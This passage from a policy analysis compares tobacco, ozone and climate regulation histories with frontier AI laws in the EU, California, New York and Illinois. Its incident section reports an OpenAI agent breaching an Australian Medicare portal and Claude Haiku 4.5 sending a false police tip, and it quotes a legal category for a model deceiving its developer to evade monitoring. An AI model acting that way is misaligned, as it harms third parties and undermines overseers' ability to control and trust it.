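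The international treaty came before the American statute. The World Health Organization's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it took effect in 2005. It commits its parties to require large warnings, restrict advertising and keep the industry out of health policymaking. Glantz and colleagues note that 164 countries had ratified it by 2009. The United States, the home country of Philip Morris, signed in 2004 but has not become a party, because no president has sent the treaty to the Senate. Many countries had warnings and advertising rules well before 2003, so the treaty mostly collected national measures and spread them to other countries.

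### The ozone treaties

Ozone regulation went much faster. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would break down the layer of ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and cooperate but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

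This was layering inside a treaty system, because governments added a protocol with limits to a convention that had none. The protocol's adjustment procedure kept it from falling behind the science. A government that wants a faster phase-out circulates a proposal six months before a meeting of the parties. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as the two thirds include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The original voting rule used shares of world consumption instead of these two majorities. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, about six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

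The parties used this procedure quickly. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. But an adjustment can only tighten controls on chemicals already on the list. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI law could similarly let a regulator lower a threshold but require new legislation to cover a new kind of system. The regulator could then prevent drift caused by an outdated threshold, but the law could still drift if developers built kinds of system it didn't cover.

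It also helped that replacements for CFCs existed or were within reach. Spray cans could use other propellants, and many electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. For refrigeration, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had studied alternatives in the 1970s but dropped the work around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely. American producers opposed controls until 1986. By then the US government faced a lawsuit demanding that it regulate CFCs under its own Clean Air Act, and the producers preferred an international limit that would also bind their foreign competitors. DuPont resumed its work on alternatives, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The prospect of limits was therefore a large part of why companies finished developing the substitutes that made the treaty easier.

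The companies that lost the CFC market could sell replacements for CFCs, often at a higher price. Frontier AI developers have no obvious equivalent. A developer told to stop at a certain level of capability could sell smaller or more specialised models, but it has raised its money on the promise of more capable ones.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one group of replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, do not deplete ozone but trap a great deal of heat. In October 2016, in Kigali, the parties amended the protocol to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following decades. This gave the ozone treaty a climate purpose, which its existing meetings, expert panels and fund for poorer countries could serve. It was a formal conversion, because the parties amended the text rather than reinterpreting it, and each country had to ratify the change. The US Senate, which had approved the original protocol by 83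 votes to 0, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 to 27, with support from American manufacturers that had already developed the next generation of refrigerants.

The ozone case shows that a weak agreement can become a strict one within a few years under favourable conditions. It offers little evidence about how to get round an industry that keeps opposing regulation, because by 1987 the main American CFC producer no longer wanted to block a treaty.

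### Greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act

The third history depends on how a few words in the Clean Air Act are read. The US Congress wrote the modern version of the act in 1970, mainly with smog in mind. It tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that may endanger public health or welfare. In 1999 a group of private organisations petitioned the EPA to apply this to greenhouse gases. The agency refused in 2003, partly on the basis of the tobacco ruling, since Congress had passed no law to limit these emissions either.

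In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. The majority held that greenhouse gases fit the act's broad definition of an air pollutant. It distinguished the tobacco case because emission standards would not lead to a ban on cars and no later laws conflicted with regulating greenhouse gases. In December 2009, under a new administration, the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" obliged the agency to set emission standards, which it adopted in 2010 and applied from model year 2012. The result was conditional release, because a manufacturer cannot sell a new car in the United States without an EPA certificate that the car meets the standards.

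Revision failed in the same period. The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2009 to cap national emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Conversion therefore produced a limit when a comprehensive law could not pass, much as Hacker's table would predict. The carmakers had accepted a national standard in 2009, partly to avoid a separate one in California.

Power companies and coal-producing states fought harder against the EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015, which set limits that assumed utilities would shift from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 before it took effect, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it held by six votes to three that the agency could not base limits on such a shift. Under what the Court called the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and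 political significance. The majority relied partly on the tobacco ruling, in which the Court had said that judges should use common sense about whether Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political magnitude". The failed conversion in tobacco regulation had thus made conversion harder for greenhouse gases, and the doctrine is now a legal risk for any attempt to stretch an old statute to AI. Power-sector emissions fell anyway, mainly because gas and renewable power had become cheap. The plan aimed to cut the sector's carbon dioxide to 32% below its 2005 level by 2030, and the sector reached that target by 2019.

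The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, and the rescission took effect on 20 April (J. J. Keller, *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers no longer have to measure, control or report greenhouse gases from any highway vehicle, including earlier model years, according to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency's argument was mostly legal. Nashashibi (2026), in *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards*, reports that it cited its reading of the statute and the major questions doctrine. Congress had not changed the vehicle provision. The agency had converted it in 2009 by reading it broadly, and reversed that conversion by adopting a narrower reading.

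The rescission covered only vehicles and left the limits on power plants and other stationary sources in place, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. On 14 September 2026 the EPA's administrator signed a repeal of most of the 2024 power plant standards, along with a proposal, set out in EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2026), to rescind the findings behind the rest. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the vehicle decision in March, and health groups, states and cities have challenged the power plant repeal. All of these cases were still pending on 19 November 2026, according to Jones (2026), *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*. The finding is not in force for now, but a court could still restore it.

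In a related case, Boulder, Colorado, is suing two oil companies under state law for climate damage. In October 2026 the companies argued before the Supreme Court that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, displaces such claims. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, points out that the Justice Department supported the companies by calling the EPA the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gases, while the EPA was denying that it had authority to regulate those gases. An industry would gain most from a federal power that officials leave unused but that still blocks state action, much as the ERISA clause did for American employers.

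### How long the gradual routes took

| | Tobacco (US) | Ozone | Greenhouse gases (US vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main modes | Layering, then failed conversion, then revision | Layering within a treaty, later conversion | Conversion, since reversed |
| Industry's response | Sought preemption, sued, then helped write the statute | Opposed limits until 1986, then backed a treaty | Carmakers accepted a national standard |
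| First measure | Warning label, 1965 | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Endangerment finding, 2009 |
| First binding limit | FDA approval of new products, 2009 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Vehicle standards, 2010 |
| Years between | 44 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| Since then | Statute in force, picture warnings delayed | Tightened repeatedly | Repealed in 2026, in litigation |

The number of years each case took depends heavily on where one starts counting. The ozone protocol took nine years if counted from the American spray can ban of 1978, and the greenhouse gas standards took eleven from the petition of 1999. The tobacco figure would shrink to about five if a ban on broadcast advertising counted as a limit on the product. Even so, the order is probably right. Tobacco was slowest, and its industry resisted longest and was the only one with no other product to sell its customers.

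Conversion produced a limit quickly once a court had approved it, but the vehicle standards lasted only as long as the executive branch wanted them. The tobacco statute took far longer to pass and has outlasted several changes of government. Someone who wants limits on AI soon might reasonably try conversion first, but would then have to get the limits written into law before an administration opposed to them took office.

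Three cases cannot establish much more than this, and these three are not independent, because the tobacco ruling shaped both greenhouse gas decisions. They are also well known partly because something happened in them. If an industry quietly stopped every rule at the first step, historians would have little to write about, so famous cases probably make the gradual route look more successful than it is.

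The technology also changed slowly in all three cases. A cigarette in 2009 was much like one in 1965, and a CFC molecule does not change, so regulators could spend years in court and still have a rule that fitted the product. If a rule on frontier AI took even eleven years, the time between the climate petition and the first car standards, it would apply to systems that nobody had in mind when the argument began. The harms it was meant to prevent might also occur before it took effect.

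## Reporting and audit duties: what the laws say and what followed

The first legal duties on frontier AI developers came quickly compared with tobacco or climate regulation. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, about a year and a half after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law on the most capable models. Almost everything these four laws require is disclosure, the lowest grade of limit. Illinois also requires audits from 2028, which are one grade higher, and only the EU has given an authority the power to take a model off the market.

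### The four laws

The EU's act covers many kinds of AI, and its Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do widespread harm to health, safety, rights or society in the EU. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *Article 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, gives the deadline for these reports only as "without undue delay".

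Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that fills in the details, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. Signing is optional. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets Article 55, while one that does not sign has to show this another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

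The Code's text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires two main documents. The first is a framework that sets out how the company assesses risk and how much risk it will accept. The second is a report on each model, which the company must give to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, by the day the model goes on the market. The AI Office's copy must be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. It must include the results of the safety tests and, for each relevant test, at least five random samples of what the model did, so that officials can form their own view. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

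The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came next, with two tiers of duties. Any company that trains a model above a compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments in each model report. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. New York and Illinois copied this structure, much of it word for word.

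| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Act June 2024, Code July 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025, final text March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
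| Published | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus audit reports |
| Filed with officials | Full framework, full model reports, serious incidents | Critical incidents, internal-use risk summaries | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus audit reports |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
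| Outside checks | External model evaluation, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Who enforces | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office for disclosure statements | Attorney general, and the emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
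| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Can an authority withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No | No |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

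The fines differ more than anything else in the table. California's framework rules apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of €300 million. The American fines apply per violation and could add up, but a large developer could probably treat a single one as a minor expense.

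### What each law added

California's main addition to the EU model was public disclosure. Under the Code, the full documents go to officials and the public may see only summaries. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks online, although they may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security. It also turned formerly voluntary promises into obligations by letting the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

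California also protected employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report serious dangers. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU Code had pointed out gaps in EU law on such protections and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

New York's legislature passed the first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in June 2025, before California acted. The governor signed it that December and the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the final version as closer to California's law but identifies the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer cannot wait for a full investigation. New York left out protection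 for whistleblowers.

The office that New York created inside its Department of Financial Services may matter more than the shorter deadline. It will have the power to write rules and its own staff, paid for by the large developers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also started out weak and had a staff, but it had organised allies who could go to court. New York's law rules out private lawsuits, and so does Illinois's. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California's has no such express ban and lets covered employees sue over retaliation. New York's office can require more reporting and publication, but nothing in the act lets it set a safety standard that a model has to meet.

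The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Two law firm articles, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), identify this as the main difference from the other two states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine also says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal channel for employee complaints, with monthly updates to the person who complained. That seems to be a mistake, because California's statute already requires both.

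Proposals to require audits had failed in both of the earlier states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that an early version of the New York bill required outside evaluation, but the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois then adopted annual audits within about a year. This is the best example so far of mild AI rules leading to a stricter one, because the Illinois auditor checks compliance with framework duties that the state copied from California. But the connection is only in the wording of the laws. Nothing in the Illinois statute indicates that a filing under California's law prompted it, and Illinois legislators might have required audits anyway.

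California and Illinois both forbid their cities and counties to regulate frontier developers in this area, so the kind of city council campaign that worked against smoking is not available there. However, under all three state laws, the new duties add to other legal obligations and do not limit existing remedies. Such a clause would have helped the FDA in 2000, when tobacco companies used six milder laws as evidence that Congress wanted nothing stronger. It should make it harder for a developer to argue in state court that the new AI law replaced the old consumer law, although it does not control how a federal court reads a federal statute.

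### What an Illinois auditor will check

The auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

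The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. A company that carefully follows an undemanding framework should pass, while one that sometimes falls short of an ambitious framework may not. A bad audit does not directly affect a release, but it could still be expensive, because breaking one's own framework is a violation and the audit report would give the attorney general much of the evidence.

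The attorney general may have trouble seeing the full report. The act gives state officials a redacted copy and, on request, access to the report "with redactions". But another clause keeps unredacted copies held by the state out of public records, which suggests the drafters expected officials to obtain some. A court may have to decide which reading is right.

Under the EU Code, by contrast, external evaluators test the model itself. A signatory that uses no external evaluators must explain in its model report how it met the Code's conditions for an exception. The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model. These EU checks address the danger more directly than the Illinois audit does, but they are less predictable, because a company may qualify for an exception and the Commission may not have the staff. The Illinois audit and the EU checks both belong to the second grade, outside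 checking.

### Who can stop a release

The European Commission's page on Article 93 of the act describes the strongest power in any of the four laws. The Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with the request.

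This power is weaker than a licence, because a company can put its model on the market without asking permission and the Commission can act only afterwards. It still belongs with the upper two grades of limit, because someone other than the developer can stop a release. The EU created the power by revision, writing it into a comprehensive statute rather than building up small rules over many years. However, it fitted the provisions on general-purpose models into a bill designed mainly for other kinds of AI.

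The Code also requires companies to decide whether to proceed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a page comparing company practice with the Code, calls this a "go/no-go" choice that depends on whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. But the condition is self-imposed, because the company writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office reads the company's documentation.

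No American state has a power like Article 93. From January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement and payment of their assessed share of the administrative costs. This makes release, and even development, legally conditional, but in substance the requirement is only to register. The statement identifies the company, its owners, its offices and three contact people, and the law gives officials no ground for refusing a complete one because the model is dangerous. The penalty for having no statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid assessment.

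Even so, a legislature that later wanted a licensing system could create one by amending this provision to require that the statement include a satisfactory test result or a clean audit. This small change to the text would have a very large effect, and industry lobbyists would presumably notice it.

### What companies have done so far

It is hard to tell how much the laws have changed what companies publish, because the largest developers began publishing before they had to. The Future of Life Institute's page lists the safety frameworks that were current in November 2025 from OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (May), Meta (July), xAI (August) and Google DeepMind (September). California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September, a week after the last of these. The page lists no framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

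Some of these companies may have been preparing for the EU's duties, which began to apply in August 2025, so the dates do not prove that the frameworks were purely voluntary. But legislators were clearly copying industry as well. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with developers' existing practices. California's legislators acknowledged in their statute that publishing a framework had become common practice, but complained that some developers' reports were not consistent or sufficient. The main effect of a publication duty on the five leading companies is probably to stop them from withdrawing their frameworks later.

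In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and a different group of co-authors scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, with results ranging from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specify what capability would make them pause development. The criteria are stricter than anything in the American laws, so a low score does not mean that a company broke the law, but it suggests that a company could satisfy the law with a framework that commits it to fairly little.

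Incident filings are even harder to judge because all three states exempt them from public records requests. California must publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois from January 2029. Californians will therefore see totals for 2026 without company names. If a total is low, it will be hard to tell whether there were few incidents or companies read the definition narrowly.

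Only the EU and California could have penalised anyone by early December 2026, because the other two laws had not yet taken effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. Four months is too short a time to tell whether the AI Office is a strict regulator.

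Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. When the Code came out, its chairs praised the Office's experts but warned that there were too few and that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Model reports, six-monthly updates and incident reports all need expert readers. If the Office cannot keep up, filings would go unread while the duties stayed in force, which Mahoney and Thelen would count as drift through lax enforcement.

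### Two incidents under four laws

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 help test these definitions. In June, an OpenAI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

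The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, and four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

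A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The Medicare breach may well match that kind of conduct, if nobody was supervising the agent at the time, but it fell far short of the required harm because nobody died and the damage was minor. The deception category would apply only if the agent had also tricked OpenAI. So OpenAI most likely had no duty to report the breach to California, whose law was the only one of the three in force. If the breach had met the definition and OpenAI had discovered it on 30 June, the report would have been due by 15 July in California, or by 3 July under the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois. Those two states use the same definition as California,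 so an identical breach in 2027 would probably not have to be reported there either.

The EU result is different because the Code sorts incidents by type and does not require a minimum number of deaths. A company must report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks, to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. On the same assumption about discovery, OpenAI would have had until 5 July. It would then have had to submit an update every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). *Recital 115* of the act refers to incidents that arise from a model's development as well as its use, so arguing that the agent was only undergoing a test would not help OpenAI.

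The breach was probably reportable in the EU, but there is a respectable case that it was not. A breach with minor effects might not count as "serious", and the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*). The harm also took place in Australia, while the act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market. In any event, the Commission had no power to enforce the duty until August. Any report would also have been subject to the act's confidentiality rules, so the lack of a public one proves little about what OpenAI filed.

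The Philadelphia tip falls outside all four laws. It caused no serious harm, and the state laws list murder, assault, extortion and theft, but not false reports to the police. The tip also does not fit any of the EU Code's categories. It is unclear whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was trained with enough computation to count as a frontier model.

Two softer duties might have brought it to officials' attention. Under the Code, a company has to update its report on a model if near misses materially undermine its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Anthropic could also have mentioned the tip in one of its summaries to California, if it had considered the event relevant to catastrophic risk from internal use. In both cases, the company is the first to judge whether the event matters.

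The complaints from Canberra and Philadelphia were about different kinds of delay, and the laws do little about either. The deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice one has not missed a deadline. The EU Code goes somewhat further than the state laws, because it expects companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research, and to give outsiders a way to report them. None of these laws generally requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI's report would have gone to Brussels, and OpenAI could have waited until September to tell the Australian government without breaking any of the four laws, although ordinary data breach rules might still have required earlier notice.

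A lower reporting threshold would produce much more information about failures while they are still small. New York may be able to lower the threshold without a new statute, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and a rule on near misses seems to qualify. Developers would probably argue that the legislature defined a critical incident narrowly on purpose, and a court might agree.

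### Compliance on paper

The main objection to these duties is that companies can comply on paper without changing what they do. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that regulation can even reduce an organisation's control over its AI. Under pressure to look responsible, organisations set up ethics committees without a veto and compliance roles with no say in release decisions. Authority then spreads across so many departments that nobody can act quickly when something goes wrong.

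The paper is conceptual and tests none of this with data. Much of it concerns banks, hospitals and public agencies that buy AI from suppliers and cannot see inside it. A frontier developer does not have that problem because it builds and runs its own models. The argument about committees without power applies more easily to frontier developers, since a developer can set up a risk committee and publish a long framework while the same few executives still decide whether to release a model.

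The American laws could also make frameworks weaker. California, New York and Illinois let each developer write its own framework and then penalise it for breaking what it wrote. A cautious lawyer would respond by replacing specific commitments with words like "appropriate" and "as needed". The laws allow this as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. New York guards against vagueness a little by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Comparing successive versions of the same company's framework would help show whether its commitments are becoming weaker.

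CSIS's account of state politics gives the objection some support. The most demanding bills failed, and the ones that became law resembled what the industry was already doing. One would expect this if companies can accept only rules that burden them little.

A second objection is that fixed costs favour large companies. Suppose a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on these, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. The fees in New York and Illinois could have a similar effect. Both laws charge large developers "pro rata" shares but don't specify what the shares are proportional to. An equal split would weigh most on the smallest of these developers.

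The drafters limited this problem. The American rules exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the frameworks, audits and fees, and the EU Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms. The burden should therefore fall mainly on companies just above the $500 million threshold, whose rivals are many times larger. That could still help the leaders keep their position, as the FDA law probably helped Philip Morris, but the cost of training a frontier model probably keeps out far more competitors than an auditor's fee does.

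Even paper compliance can become useful later. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by Cooley, another law firm, describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work. It compares this to the audits in the EU's Digital Services Act and in a South Carolina law on the design of online services for children. A regulator that wanted to make release conditional on a test would need a list of developers, a legal definition of the models it covers, records of past tests, and people outside the companies who know how to check them. The four laws are starting to provide these. Companies must keep for five years the unredacted versions of what they publish, and Illinois auditors will have seen the companies' internal processes. Officials in New York and Illinois must also report on their state's law every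 year and may recommend changes, which gives them a regular opportunity to propose further requirements.

This reply is plausible, and the audits support it to some degree, since Illinois could write a short audit clause only because the duties to be audited already existed. But it depends on what regulators could do with the material, and they may never have the votes or the staff to do it. The objection is already partly true, because the published frameworks commit companies to rather little and the two best-known incidents of the summer fall outside the definition in every state law.

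The Illinois audits will be the best test of who is right. If auditors find material deviations and the attorney general acts on them, developers will have a reason to take their own frameworks seriously. If every report finds substantial compliance with a vague document, the audits will mostly give developers something to show legislators. The first reports will not appear before 2028, by which time developers will have replaced their models several times.

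## Fixed thresholds and changing technology: measuring drift

Whether a developer has any of these reporting and audit duties depends mainly on how much arithmetic went into training its model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. California's is ten times higher, at 10^26, and New York and Illinois copied it.

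Compute thresholds stay fixed while the technology changes in two ways that have opposite effects. Developers use more computation in their largest training runs each year, so more models cross a given threshold. They also learn to get the same abilities from less computation, so models below the threshold gain abilities that once required a model above it. Researchers have estimated the rates of both changes, which makes these thresholds one of the few parts of AI law where anyone can measure drift.

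### What the laws count

The EU act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A provider can contest this by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

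California's definition has no such flexibility. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. The California Legislature specified that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

New York's first version applied only if the computation also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", which the National Law Review explained as using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final text adopts California's definition, which has neither provision. Dropping the cost test removed a source of drift, because chips get cheaper. If training costs followed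 the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar measured by Epoch AI, a research group, a $100 million run would cost about $67 million after one year and fall below the threshold. However, the final text also lost a protection against small models that gain a large model's abilities through distillation.

### Growth in training computation

Suppose the largest training run uses C FLOP and grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it uses C × g^t, so it passes a threshold T after

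t = ln(T/C) / ln(g) years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At g = 5, raising a threshold tenfold delays the crossing by ln(10)/ln(5), or about 1.4 years, so a developer that kept pace with the frontier would reach California's threshold only 17 months after the EU's.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run should have passed 10^26 about a year later. The first model that Epoch found above that line was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4. But Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4, or almost exactly fivefold growth per year. The average rate was right, but the growth came in a jump, so the formula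 is more useful for planning several years ahead than for predicting a date.

### Gains in efficiency

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, a capability that once took T FLOP takes T/a^t after t years. With a = 3, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25/27 three years later, or about 3.7 × 10^23, which is less than 4% of the EU threshold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares three estimates close to this illustrative rate. Epoch found that the required computation halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 3, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4. A December 2025 forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argued that the rate is far higher when later developers are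 matching an earlier model's scores. Commenters disputed that figure, but one argument in the discussion was that 3 is too low because estimates based on pre-training alone leave out distillation and later training.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP needed after three years for a capability that took 10^25 | Months until Grok-3's capability fits under 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (Epoch AI) | 4.4 × 10^23 | 18 |
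| 3 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 17 |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 13 |
| 60 times (forum post) | 4.6 × 10^19 | 4 to 5 |

The three-year figure in the last row is hard to believe, since a single good graphics card could do that much arithmetic in a couple of weeks. But even at Epoch's slower rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less training compute than the EU threshold by the end of 2023, before the EU had adopted the act. Since about August 2026, a developer could have matched Grok-3 without training what California defines as a "frontier model". These dates are extrapolations from an average, and efficiency gains differ a lot between tasks.

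A company that wants to stay at the frontier uses about five times as much computation each year and remains above a fixed threshold, while a company that only wants the abilities the leaders had two years ago can use less each year until it drops below. A fixed threshold therefore identifies the leading developers fairly well, but it gets steadily worse at identifying a particular dangerous ability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer because it took less computation to build. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. Their findings say that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

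### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The list seems to stop around the middle of 2025. Two forecasts from that spring extend the count: Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

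| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
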